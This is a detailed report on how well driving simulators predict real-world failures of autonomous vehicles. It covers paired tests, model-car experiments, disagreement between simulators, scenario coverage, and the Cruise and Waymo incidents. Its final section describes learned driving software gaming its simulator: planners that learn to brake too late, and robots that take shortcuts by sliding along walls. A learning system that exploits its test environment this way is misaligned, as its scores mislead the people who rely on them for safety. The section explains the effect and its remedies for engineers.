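Luo and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot, where it barely helped. They measured how closely the robot followed speed and direction commands in 200 paired tests, and added 400 tests run only in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real error was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, and the overall variance fell by only about 6%.

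The paired runs need to reflect the conditions of deployment, including the weather, roads and traffic. Suppose the simulator is accurate on dry roads but overstates the distance to other vehicles by 2 metres in rain, and all the paired runs took place on dry roads. The pairs would show no error, but if 30% of the additional simulations involved rain, the estimate would be too high by 0.6 metres when β is 1. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect interesting or dangerous scenarios rather than representative ones.

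The real runs must also be numerous enough to include some failures. If the software fails in one scenario in 1,000, a set of 138 real runs has an 87% chance of containing no failure. Every real result is then 0, so the correlation between simulated and real failures is undefined. The calculation sets β to zero, as if there were no link, and estimates a failure rate of zero with zero variance, which a careless reader could mistake for certainty. The NVIDIA experiment avoided this problem by estimating averages of quantities that vary from run to run. But the closest distance can average 10 metres even if there is an occasional collision, and the researchers say that rare extremes and known failure modes need separate tests.

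Developers can stage dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road if they correct for the difference when estimating the failure rate. Luo and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which weights each run by how common its situation is in real driving relative to the test set. If sudden cut-ins make up half of the paired runs but 1% of the situations on the road, each cut-in gets a weight of 0.02 and every other run a weight of 1.98. Developers need road data to determine the 1% figure, because an error in it carries over directly to the estimated failure rate.

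## What experiments with the same software in both worlds have found

Several research groups have used paired tests to measure how well a simulator predicts failures. The two experiments that trace failures in most detail used model cars, which can crash without hurting anyone. Some of the work dates from 2020 and 2021 and used networks and simulators that developers have since replaced, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current products, though the causes of the failures are more likely to still apply.

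### One simulator, errors in both directions

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale open-source electric model car. It drove at up to 5 kilometres per hour around a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with no traffic or obstacles. The researchers built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's.

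The researchers tested three neural network designs: DAVE-2, from NVIDIA, and Chauffeur and Epoch, from a competition held by the online school Udacity. Each network only turns camera images into steering angles. The researchers trained each design twice, once on 30 laps that a person drove in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the real track. The virtual and real vehicles therefore used the same network designs and training method but different learned weights, so premise 1 (the same program in both places) holds only in part. All six trained networks then completed 50 laps in their own world without leaving the track.

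During those laps, a statistical test found no significant difference between the distributions of steering angles in the two worlds. The paths still differed, which a comparison of steering angles alone would have missed. The simulator reported the car's distance from the centre line directly, while on the real track the researchers estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres. The difference in this distance between the two worlds was large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch, though statistically significant for all three. The real car also drove less smoothly. Stocco and his co-authors suggest two causes: noise in the real images, and the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels, which the simulator left out. At its top speed of 1.4 metres per second, the car would travel 7 centimetres during a 50-millisecond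 delay, more than an eighth of the track's width.

To make the cars fail, the researchers altered the camera images as the cars drove. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They also used adversarial images, in which a faint pattern computed from the network's training data pushes the steering to one side. They ran one lap in the simulator and one on the real track for each combination of network and disturbance, for a total of 321 laps in each.

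| Disturbance | World | Completed the lap | Left the track but recovered | Left the track for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | simulated | 88 | 45 | 152 |
| Corrupted images | real | 79 | 15 | 191 |
| Adversarial images | simulated | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Adversarial images | real | 14 | 0 | 22 |

With corrupted images, the simulator underestimated how severe the failures would be. There were only slightly more failures on the real track (206, against 197 in simulation), but many more of them were severe. With adversarial images, the simulator overestimated the number of failures, with 32 in simulation and 22 in reality.

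Both errors may have occurred because the simulated images were too clean. Real images already contain noise and uneven light, so corrupting them makes difficult images even harder. Adversarial patterns depend on fairly exact pixel values, and Stocco and colleagues argue that the noise in real images weakens them. If a single safety margin were used to correct the simulator, making it large enough to cover the failures the simulator missed with corrupted images would worsen the false alarms with adversarial images.

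The experiment can't show exactly how much of the difference came from the simulator. Most of the gap with adversarial images came from Chauffeur, which failed 8 of 12 laps in simulation and none on the real track. The real car ran a separately trained Chauffeur, which may have been more robust. The networks also included a random element, so a repeated lap could have ended differently. The corruptions, including rain, were digital filters, so no water reached the lens or the floor.

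The researchers also examined 86 disturbances that a car had survived in simulation. (Their tables are slightly inconsistent, since the laps counted above include 92 simulated passes.) In 25 of them (29%), the real car left the track, usually without returning. The researchers then tested whether the simulator could indicate which passes to distrust. While a network was driving, they ran each image through it many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the steering angle varied, since high variation means that the network is uncertain.

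Of the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, 21 failed on the real track, compared with 4 of the other 44. Testing only the first group on the track would have found 84% of the failures that the simulator missed, with about half the physical tests. Uncertainty is therefore a good way to decide what to test next, but the 9% failure rate among the other passes is far too high for a safety claim.

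### Which parts of the test have to be real

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared the same driving software in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests, which differed in how much of the test was real. The vehicle was again a small car based on the Donkey Car, but with a depth sensor as well as a camera. It had to stay in its lane and avoid stationary obstacles in two rooms, while motion-capture cameras tracked its position to within a millimetre.

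The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a DAVE-2 network trained on 50 laps of real driving. The modular system detected obstacles in the depth data, planned a path around them and followed it. Both systems ran on the same workstation in every kind of test. This removed differences in computing time from the comparison, but it also means the experiment did not test for failures caused by a slower onboard computer.

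The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car either hit an obstacle or left the road.

| Driving system and course | Real test | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
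| Modular, obstacles in and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, every kind of test gave the correct result, so a developer who validated the simulator only on that course would have found perfect agreement between simulation and reality.

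On the harder course, simulation gave false alarms about the end-to-end system, which steered off the road in all five simulated runs. The network had learned from real photographs, and the simulated images looked quite different. Simulated views of obstacles scored 0.21 on a common measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing did not help, because it used a real car but fed the network the same simulated images.

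For the unfamiliar room, the same simulator wrongly predicted that the same network would succeed. The network failed every time in the real room, which had a different floor, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. The researchers think it drove without trouble in simulation because the simulator's unchanging scenery left out much of what was new about the room.

The modular system failed for a different reason. On the harder course, it detected the obstacles too late in half the runs with real depth data, but never with the simulator's ideal data. To confirm this, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. These results show, on a physical vehicle, the danger of perfect object lists described earlier.

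#### Steering errors that did not change the verdict

The researchers also sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars without a driving system in between. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions, so the simulator did not reproduce the real car's uneven steering mechanism. The simulated car also stopped in 16 centimetres, while the real car needed 18. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminated the steering error, as expected, because it uses the real car.

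Yet when given exact obstacle positions, both the real and simulated cars completed the course. Steering feedback can mask errors in the car's physical response, but it cannot help with an obstacle the software has not detected. The researchers conclude that errors in perception mattered more than errors in physical response. That ranking probably depends on the vehicle and its speed. The small car drove slowly indoors and hardly needed its tyres' full grip, whereas a loaded truck needs it to make an emergency stop.

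#### How far mixed reality can be trusted

Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing in every row of the table. Its images scored 0.93 for similarity, compared with 0.21 for simulated images, because most of each image came from the real camera. It placed virtual obstacles less accurately towards the edges of the view. With two obstacles side by side 1.6 metres ahead, the virtual ones overlapped their real counterparts by only 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match.

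The close match is also based on few runs. Four failures in eight are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%, so two tests with that result could have very different true rates. Chance is a less likely explanation for the simulator's lack of failures on the same course. If the true rate in simulation were 50%, eight clean runs in a row would have a 1 in 256 chance. Every obstacle was stationary, so the experiment did not test whether virtual pedestrians or drivers react realistically.

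### Repeating simulated failures with a full-size car

Tests on a model car cannot establish how a full-size car will behave, because the two differ in weight, speed, sensors and brakes. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took failures from a simulator and repeated them with a real autonomous car and a pedestrian dummy at GoMentum Station, a large test site in California.

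They first scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras and turned the scans into a virtual copy that included bumps and cracks in the road. The car and the simulator used the same detailed map. The researchers then described one scenario in Scenic, a programming language for defining a range of situations and how likely each one is. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second, stops in the road and then walks on. The scenario varies when she starts, how far she walks before stopping, and how long she hesitates.

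A second tool, VerifAI, drew values for these quantities, ran the simulations and scored each one against a formal safety requirement. A positive score means the car met the requirement, and the higher the score, the larger the change needed to violate it. The researchers then picked safe and unsafe cases that represented different kinds of behaviour and repeated them on the track.

Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, with no collisions. Repeated simulations of the same case varied too, but they differed less from each other than from the track results, so this variation does not explain the whole gap between simulation and track.

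Both percentages are uncertain. The one for unsafe cases could come from as few as 8 runs, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 91%. The one for safe cases could come from as few as 15, which would give an interval of 68% to almost 100%. Both percentages also describe only one scenario, on flat streets at speeds below 30 miles per hour.

These percentages do not show what share of all real failures the simulator would catch, because the researchers chose the track tests by their simulated results. That share depends on how common simulated failures are in the whole range of situations. If 20 of every 100 situations failed in simulation, then at the measured rates 12.5 of those 20 would also fail on the track, along with 5.3 of the 80 that passed. The simulator would catch 12.5 of 17.8 real failures, or 70%. If only 5 of every 100 failed in simulation, 3.1 of those 5 would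 fail on the track, along with 6.3 of the 95 that passed, and the simulator would catch only a third of the real failures. As the software improves and simulated failures become rarer, a larger share of the remaining real failures is in situations that passed in simulation. To find them, a developer has to test some of those situations on the track.

The hidden failure rate of about 7% is much lower than the 29% that Stocco and colleagues found, but the difference does not show which simulator is better, because Stocco's team deliberately pushed its networks to the point of failure, where a small difference can change the result. A simulated pass is less trustworthy if its margin is small. The scores from VerifAI could help, since they show which passes came closest to breaking the requirement.

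The paired tests at Volvo Cars and NVIDIA, and those behind Waabi's 99.7% score, also used full-size vehicles. Their published results mainly cover how closely movements or average distances in simulation matched those in the real world. Fremont and colleagues report how often the simulated and real tests gave the same verdict, which is closer to what is needed to support a safety claim.

### When two simulators disagree

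Many developers can't repeat simulated failures on a track, but they can repeat them in a second simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tried this with PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators for the car industry. In both, they tested the same version of PeVi, an industrial system that warns a driver about pedestrians but does not steer or brake.

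In every test, a car drove along a straight street and a pedestrian crossed from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, looking for cases in which the two came close together. The researchers counted a collision or near miss as a safety violation if PeVi had not detected the pedestrian. They defined a near miss as a gap of at most one metre or a time to collision of at most half a second.

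The search found violations in both simulators, but the causes it identified differed between them. The only consistent finding was that PeVi was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 kilometres per hour. When the researchers moved dangerous scenarios from one simulator to the other, the violations and the movements of the cars and pedestrians differed notably. The simulators' sensor models may also have contributed to the differences.

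The simulators' agreement about speed is perhaps unsurprising. At 72 kilometres per hour (20 metres per second), a car covers the 20 to 85 metres to the pedestrian's starting point in one to just over four seconds, so any simulator that gets distance and time right will leave PeVi little time to react. Claims that depend on sensor details or on how a pedestrian moves need support from more than one simulator.

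The timing of the data exchange also differed between the two simulators. PreScan and PeVi exchanged data in step, whereas Pro-SiVIC broadcast a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not PeVi was ready. PeVi missed about one message in five, and then received no new data for 80 milliseconds. This communication problem could have been mistaken for a difference between the virtual worlds, but the researchers ran each scenario 20 times in Pro-SiVIC, used the most frequent result, and found that the lost messages did not affect it.

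If two simulators produce different outcomes for the same scenario, at least one of them is wrong. Borg and colleagues had no physical tests to determine which, and both could be wrong about the details. Developers can still use the disagreement to decide which scenarios are worth testing physically. An engineer who relied on PreScan alone might have spent weeks correcting a weakness that PeVi shows only in PreScan.

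### What agreement between simulators proves

A developer can also treat agreement between simulators as evidence. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) propose using two general-purpose simulators as "digital siblings". They tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch on hundreds of automatically generated roads in the Udacity and BeamNG simulators. The method generates difficult roads separately for each simulator, then runs each set in the other simulator too. It groups similar tests, estimates the probability of failure in each group, and reports a failure only if both simulators agree.

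The combination predicted failures better than either simulator did alone. But those failures took place in a third simulator, a virtual copy of a 1:16 model car, which the researchers use as a stand-in for the real one. The earlier Donkey Car experiment shows that this can be risky, since 25 of 86 disturbances that a virtual model car survived made the real one leave its track. The result supports using two simulators together to approximate a more specialised one. Whether the combination would also predict real failures better remains to be tested.

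The benefit of a second simulator also depends on how the developer combines the two simulators' results. Suppose each simulator detects 80% of real failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of tests the real car would pass. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are as follows.

| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures detected | False alarms among real passes |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator alone | 80% | 10% |
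| Both simulators must fail the test | 64% | 1% |
| Either simulator may fail the test | 96% | 19% |

Biagiola and colleagues count a failure only when both simulators report it, which suits engineers who want to avoid investigating failures that are not real. The same rule would be dangerous for a safety claim, because in this example it raises the share of missed failures from 20% to 36%. A developer making such a claim would do better to investigate any failure that either simulator reports and accept more false alarms.

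These calculations assume that the simulators make independent errors. Let m be the share of real failures that each simulator misses, and let s be the share that both miss because of a common assumption. If the remaining misses are independent, the share that both simulators miss is

s + (m − s)² / (1 − s).

If each simulator misses 20% of real failures (m) and they have no common error, both miss the same failure 4% of the time. If half of each simulator's misses come from a common assumption, so that s is 10%, both miss 11% of real failures. If all the misses come from that assumption, both miss 20%, and the second simulator catches no failures that the first one misses.

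Two simulators can easily share the same assumptions, sometimes for good reasons. Biagiola and his co-authors gave both simulators the same road shapes, lane markings and plain green surroundings to make the comparison fair. But if the network would fail on a road with worn markings, neither simulator would reveal it. Two simulators with entirely different graphics and physics may also both respond instantly to a steering command. Both would then show the car staying on the road, even if a real steering delay would take it off.

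Developers can check whether two simulators share a fault. One way is to change an assumption common to both, for example by adding a 100-millisecond steering delay or reducing tyre grip by a tenth. If both verdicts switch from pass to fail, their agreement depended on that assumption, and the developer needs to measure the real value. Another way is to run both simulators on failures that have already happened in reality. If each misses 20 out of 100 and their errors are independent, they should have about 4 misses in common. If they have 15 in common, they almost certainly share a fault.

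Such checks cover only the assumptions someone thinks to vary and the failures someone has already recorded. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the reported benefits of using multiple simulators do not show that simulators that agree with each other will also agree with physical tests. They ask toolmakers to document the dependencies their simulators share.

### How much evidence there is

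For a survey from October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a large bibliographic database in May 2026 and, from 4,195 publications, selected 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap. Of these, 132 directly compare simulation with reality, but most of those comparisons measure images, sensor data or movement rather than safety outcomes.

Only 34 of the 235 studies (14%) report a safety outcome, such as a collision rate or the time to collision. Eight report a pass, fail or disengagement rate (a disengagement is when a human driver takes over). The survey lists 76 studies that used a full-size vehicle. Comparing its lists shows that these include only nine of the 34 studies with safety outcomes and three of the eight with a pass, fail or disengagement rate. Even these studies did not necessarily compare the real vehicle's failures with simulated ones.

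A further 91 studies report no physical equipment. A study without a physical test cannot show that a vehicle's closed-loop behaviour carries over to the road, but many of these studies examine camera images or traffic models, for which recorded data may be enough. Some may also have used hardware without describing it, since the category includes studies that did not specify their equipment.

Much of the work is also hard for other researchers to check, because the survey found no published code, data or other materials for 188 of the 235 studies (80%). The literature is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Andrea Stocco co-authored the survey, both model-car experiments and the work on digital siblings. The experiments are still informative, but they would be more convincing if unrelated groups repeated them with other vehicles.

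These counts show that there is little published, peer-reviewed evidence about matching verdicts. They do not show that the simulators at Waymo, Waabi or other companies are inaccurate, because the survey excluded industrial reports and anything without a documented peer review, and it counted what studies measured, not how well their simulators performed. A company may have thousands of paired tests that it has never published. The academic results don't give the companies much support either, because tests with a model car in a laboratory are weak evidence of how well a commercial simulator reproduces wet brakes or a pedestrian at dusk.

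Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks that pair simulated tests with physical ones. These would report every combination of pass and fail, as the verdict table in the previous section does, and separate routine situations from those close to the limit. A company could publish such a table for its own simulator without revealing how the simulator works.

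## Situations never tested, and software tuned to its own simulator

A simulator with no reality gap would match the real drive exactly in every scenario that someone ran. But a developer who concludes that the vehicle is safe on the road is also making a claim about scenarios that nobody ran, and that claim depends on premise 4, relevant situations. Singh and colleagues' framework treats the two issues separately and requires a developer to justify both the fidelity and the coverage of a test before applying the result to deployment.

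### How developers choose scenarios

Many scenarios come from the fleet's own recorded drives. These contain common situations in roughly their real proportions, but few rare ones. If an event happens once per 10 million miles, a million miles of recordings has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The recordings also cover only the streets, hours and weather in which the fleet already drives. If engineers search for hard braking to find interesting moments, they will miss the hazards that the car failed to detect.

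Crash records supply more dangerous situations, but they mostly describe how people fail, and software can fail in ways that people rarely do. They also leave out near misses and traffic violations that hurt nobody.

Engineers can also construct scenarios systematically. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of scenario detail from the PEGASUS research project. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car approaching a slower one. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as both cars' speeds and the starting distance. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each. In a parameter sweep, the engineer runs every combination of chosen values. With ten values for each quantity, three quantities take 1,000 runs and eight take 100 million.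 A sweep can miss a failure that occurs only between two of the chosen values, and it always misses failures that depend on something the engineer did not make a parameter.

A search needs fewer runs than a full sweep because it uses earlier results to choose the next test. Awasthi and colleagues used one to test a motion planner on a simulated two-lane highway. Their program first runs a few scattered scenarios and scores how dangerous each one was. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the danger of every untested scenario and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program randomly draws one of the many danger curves that fit the results so far, runs the scenario at that curve's highest point, and updates the model. Because the draw is random, the program tests poorly explored regions as well as those already found to be dangerous. Awasthi and colleagues report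 that this method found the groups of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full sweep.

The statistical model assumes that similar scenarios are about equally dangerous, so the search can miss a small, isolated group of failures. It is also hard to know when to stop searching. One stopping rule in the experiment was to end the search once it had found an example from every group of failures that the full sweep had identified, but a developer who uses the search to avoid a full sweep won't know what those groups are.

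Other search methods train the simulated road users to provoke failures. Awasthi and colleagues point out that this training must be repeated whenever the driving software changes, and that without suitable limits it can produce physically implausible failures. For example, a planner might fail to avoid a pedestrian who accelerates to 15 metres per second, which is faster than any person can run.

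Generative models, including the world models described earlier, can propose scenes that no engineer has written down, but they tend to omit what is rare in their training data. If an engineer has to describe the scene first, the results are also limited by what the engineer thinks of. Neither these models nor a search for failures shows how often a scenario occurs on real roads.

### From a pass rate to a failure rate on the road

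Suppose a developer runs two releases of its software through three kinds of simulated scenarios, 10,000 of each kind. The simulator is still perfect, so the simulated failure rates also apply to real encounters.

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Release A fails | Release B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes sharply | 900 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Another car cuts in closely | 90 | 1% | 1% |
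| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10 | 10% | 4% |

Release A passes 96.3% of the 30,000 tests and release B passes 98.2%, so B looks better. To calculate failures per million miles, the developer multiplies each failure rate by the number of encounters and adds the results:

A: 900 × 0.001 + 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.10 = 2.8

B: 900 × 0.004 + 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 4.9

On the road, release B would fail 75% more often than release A. The test set contained equal numbers of hidden pedestrians and braking cars, but on the road braking cars are 90 times as common as hidden pedestrians. By adjusting the mix of tests, the developer could give release A any pass rate from 90% to 99.9% without changing the software.

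The ranking also depends on severity. If a failure involving a pedestrian counts ten times as much as one between cars, the totals become 11.8 for A and 8.5 for B, and B becomes the better release. A developer who publishes a simulated pass rate therefore also needs to publish the frequencies and any severity weights used to calculate it. The importance sampling that Luo and colleagues suggest corrects for frequency in the same way, but only for situations in the test set.

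Suppose cars also meet a fourth situation that nobody tested, in which a police officer waves them through a red light. This happens five times per million miles, and release A fails half the time. That adds 2.5 failures per million miles, so the true total is 5.3 instead of 2.8. With 10,000 runs of each tested situation, the standard error of the 2.8 estimate is about 0.3. A million runs of each would reduce the error to 0.03, but the estimate would stay near 2.8 because none of the extra runs includes a police officer.

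Road data can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 unusual events from real drives into kinds, and 200 of those kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about 200 in 10,000, or 2%, by a standard statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds, and it no longer applies if the fleet moves to a different city. Simulated runs cannot replace the road data because the developer chose what they would contain.

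### Cruise's collision of 2 October 2023

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still struck her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her forward about 20 feet.

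Cruise's software chose its response to a collision from several characteristics, including where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The car would often pull over, but in other cases it would stay where it was. This time the software classified the impact as coming from the side and chose to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the collision for Cruise and found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car beforehand (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). However, the robotaxi failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors, which Carrier Management (2024) lists from Exponent's analysis, affected what the car did after the impact.

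For premise 4, this means that a set of pedestrian scenarios can leave out the most important decision, which is what the car does after an impact. To test that decision, a simulated scenario must include a person lying on the ground in front of the car or under it, and must continue after the impact. An engineer who listed "pedestrian crosses" and "nearby car has a collision" as separate scenarios might never have combined them.

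According to the recall report, Cruise reviewed historical driving data after the collision and ran "extensive simulation tests" of comparable circumstances, which took about three weeks, partly because such circumstances are so rare. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

This tenfold range shows how uncertain the weight of a rare scenario can be. It also suggests why road testing had given little warning. According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, released by Cruise (2024), this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in over five million miles of driving. At the estimated rates, a fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such an event.

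Cruise does not say in its recall report whether it had simulated such collisions before October 2023, so it is unclear from the report whether the scenario was missing from Cruise's tests or was simulated inaccurately. Quinn Emanuel's investigation concerned what Cruise told regulators, and its mandate excluded the safety of the vehicles and the company's safety processes.

Cruise also says that with its software update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October, but does not explain how it established this. Replaying the sensor data up to the moment of decision might be enough to support that claim, but a developer would also need to test the new rule on other collisions, including those where pulling over is safer, such as a light scrape in fast traffic.

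### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports that a Waymo car had failed to stop for one. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

The fault came from older features combined with a software change. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features did not cause the fault until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove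 on while the bus was still stopped.

A developer looking for such a regression could run the old and new releases through the same encounters with stopped buses, but a small number of runs might reveal nothing. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes in the first months of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. These figures cover different areas, so they do not give a failure rate. If the rate were one violation per 1,000 encounters, a test of 100 randomly chosen encounters would have a 90% chance of finding none. A test would need about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An engineer who suspected the conflict between the two features could find it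 with far fewer runs by making the bus and the waiting car block each other.

Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September 2025, by monitoring its cars on the road, and identified the cause in October after the rate of such events had increased. In its recall report, Waymo does not mention simulation and says only that it installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether Waymo had simulated stopped school buses before the August release, or how it tested the correction.

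In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to describe all tests and simulations related to the behaviour, including the criteria used and the findings. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the number needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

#### Violations after the correction

Austin ISD reported that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said software updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old release, because Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November. But the violations continued into 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the recall had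 fixed the defect. According to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

At least one of the later violations happened differently from the fault in the recall report. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The report is preliminary, and NTSB, the federal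 agency that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause.

Even a perfectly accurate simulation of the car's software alone could miss this event. If the simulated assistant always answers correctly, the car waits and passes the test. The scenario would have to include wrong answers at a realistic rate, which a developer can estimate only from records of real assistants. Replaying the autumn violations on the corrected software would reveal the problem only if one of them involved a wrong answer from the assistant.

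Waymo also met the school district in December 2025. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that the company and the district reviewed "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Such recordings could supply new scenarios as well as training data, though Waymo has not said which tests it used them for.

### How software comes to exploit a simulator's errors

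Even a perfect simulator would not show how the software behaves in situations that were never tested. Real simulators also contain errors, and developers use simulated results to improve the software as well as to measure it. If they keep the changes that raise the simulated score, some of those changes will raise it only because the simulator is wrong.

Software can become tuned to its simulator's errors without being trained in the simulator. Suppose engineers try 100 versions of a planner and keep the one with the highest simulated score. The versions' real performance varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, the chosen version will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean in simulation, but only half of that advantage will carry over to real driving. If the simulator's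 error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average simulated advantage rises to 5.6 points, of which only 1.1 carry over.

Training can make the effect stronger because the software changes its behaviour in whatever direction earns more reward, even if the new behaviour works only because of an error in the simulator. In the earlier example, the simulator uses a tyre friction of 0.8 but the road provides 0.7. A cautious planner that starts to brake 40 metres before an obstacle when travelling at 20 metres per second stops safely under either value. Suppose a developer then trains the planner with a reward for short journey times and a penalty for collisions. In the simulator, it can learn to delay braking until 25.5 metres before the obstacle, the shortest distance that works there. The real car would then hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

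*Sim2Real Predictivity*, the robotics paper mentioned earlier, documents such a case with identical code in simulation and reality. The researchers scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, then tested nine navigation models in the copy and on a real wheeled robot. In the simulator, a robot that drove into a wall at an angle would slide along it. The models had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through spaces where a real robot would get stuck against the wall.

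With the simulator set up as it had been for a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18, so a higher place in the competition was little evidence of a better robot. Adjusting the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. This figure should be checked on new real runs, because settings chosen to match one set of results may fit another less well.

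### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training. If friction varies between 0.5 and 0.9 from run to run, a planner that always brakes 25.5 metres before the obstacle will crash in most runs, so it will learn to brake earlier. To stop in every run, it must start braking 40.8 metres before the obstacle, which is safe on the real road but earlier than necessary. Too wide a range can make the software overcautious, and a range that leaves out the real value may not help. Randomisation also works only on quantities that someone has made adjustable. Varying floor friction would not have stopped the robots from sliding along walls if the collision rule stayed the same.

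Developers can also hold some scenarios back from training and tuning. If the software does much better on the familiar scenarios than on the held-out ones, it has probably adapted to details of the familiar set. But the held-out scenarios run in the same simulator, with the same errors, so a robot that has learned to slide along walls will also do so in simulated rooms it has never seen. And if engineers keep only the changes that raise the held-out score, they are tuning the software to that set too, even though the software never trained on it. Replacing the scenarios regularly helps if the new ones come from new road data and not from the same generator.

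Testing in a separate simulator can help detect software that exploits simulator errors. If a new release gains five points in the simulator used for training but none in another, the gain may depend on an error in the first. This check is relevant to processes like Waymo's, which trains the Driver in the same Simulator that later tests it, although Waymo has published no evidence that its software exploits errors there. But a lower score in the second simulator can be a false alarm, and the comparison can't detect errors common to both.

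New paired tests are the most direct check, because real walls and wet roads do not reproduce the simulator's mistakes. The tests have to use the new software release, since an older release that braked gently would not have tested the friction limit that the new one relies on. Engineers can repeat the situations in which training changed the software's behaviour most on a closed track.

Developers need more real tests as the software improves. Suppose a release passes 99% of its tests in simulation but only 95% in reality. If the developer runs 100 real tests and treats four or more failures as a warning, the warning will appear about 74% of the time. If the real pass rate is also 99%, it will appear only 2% of the time. A release that passes 99.9% in simulation and 99.5% in reality needs about 1,000 real tests for the same reliability.

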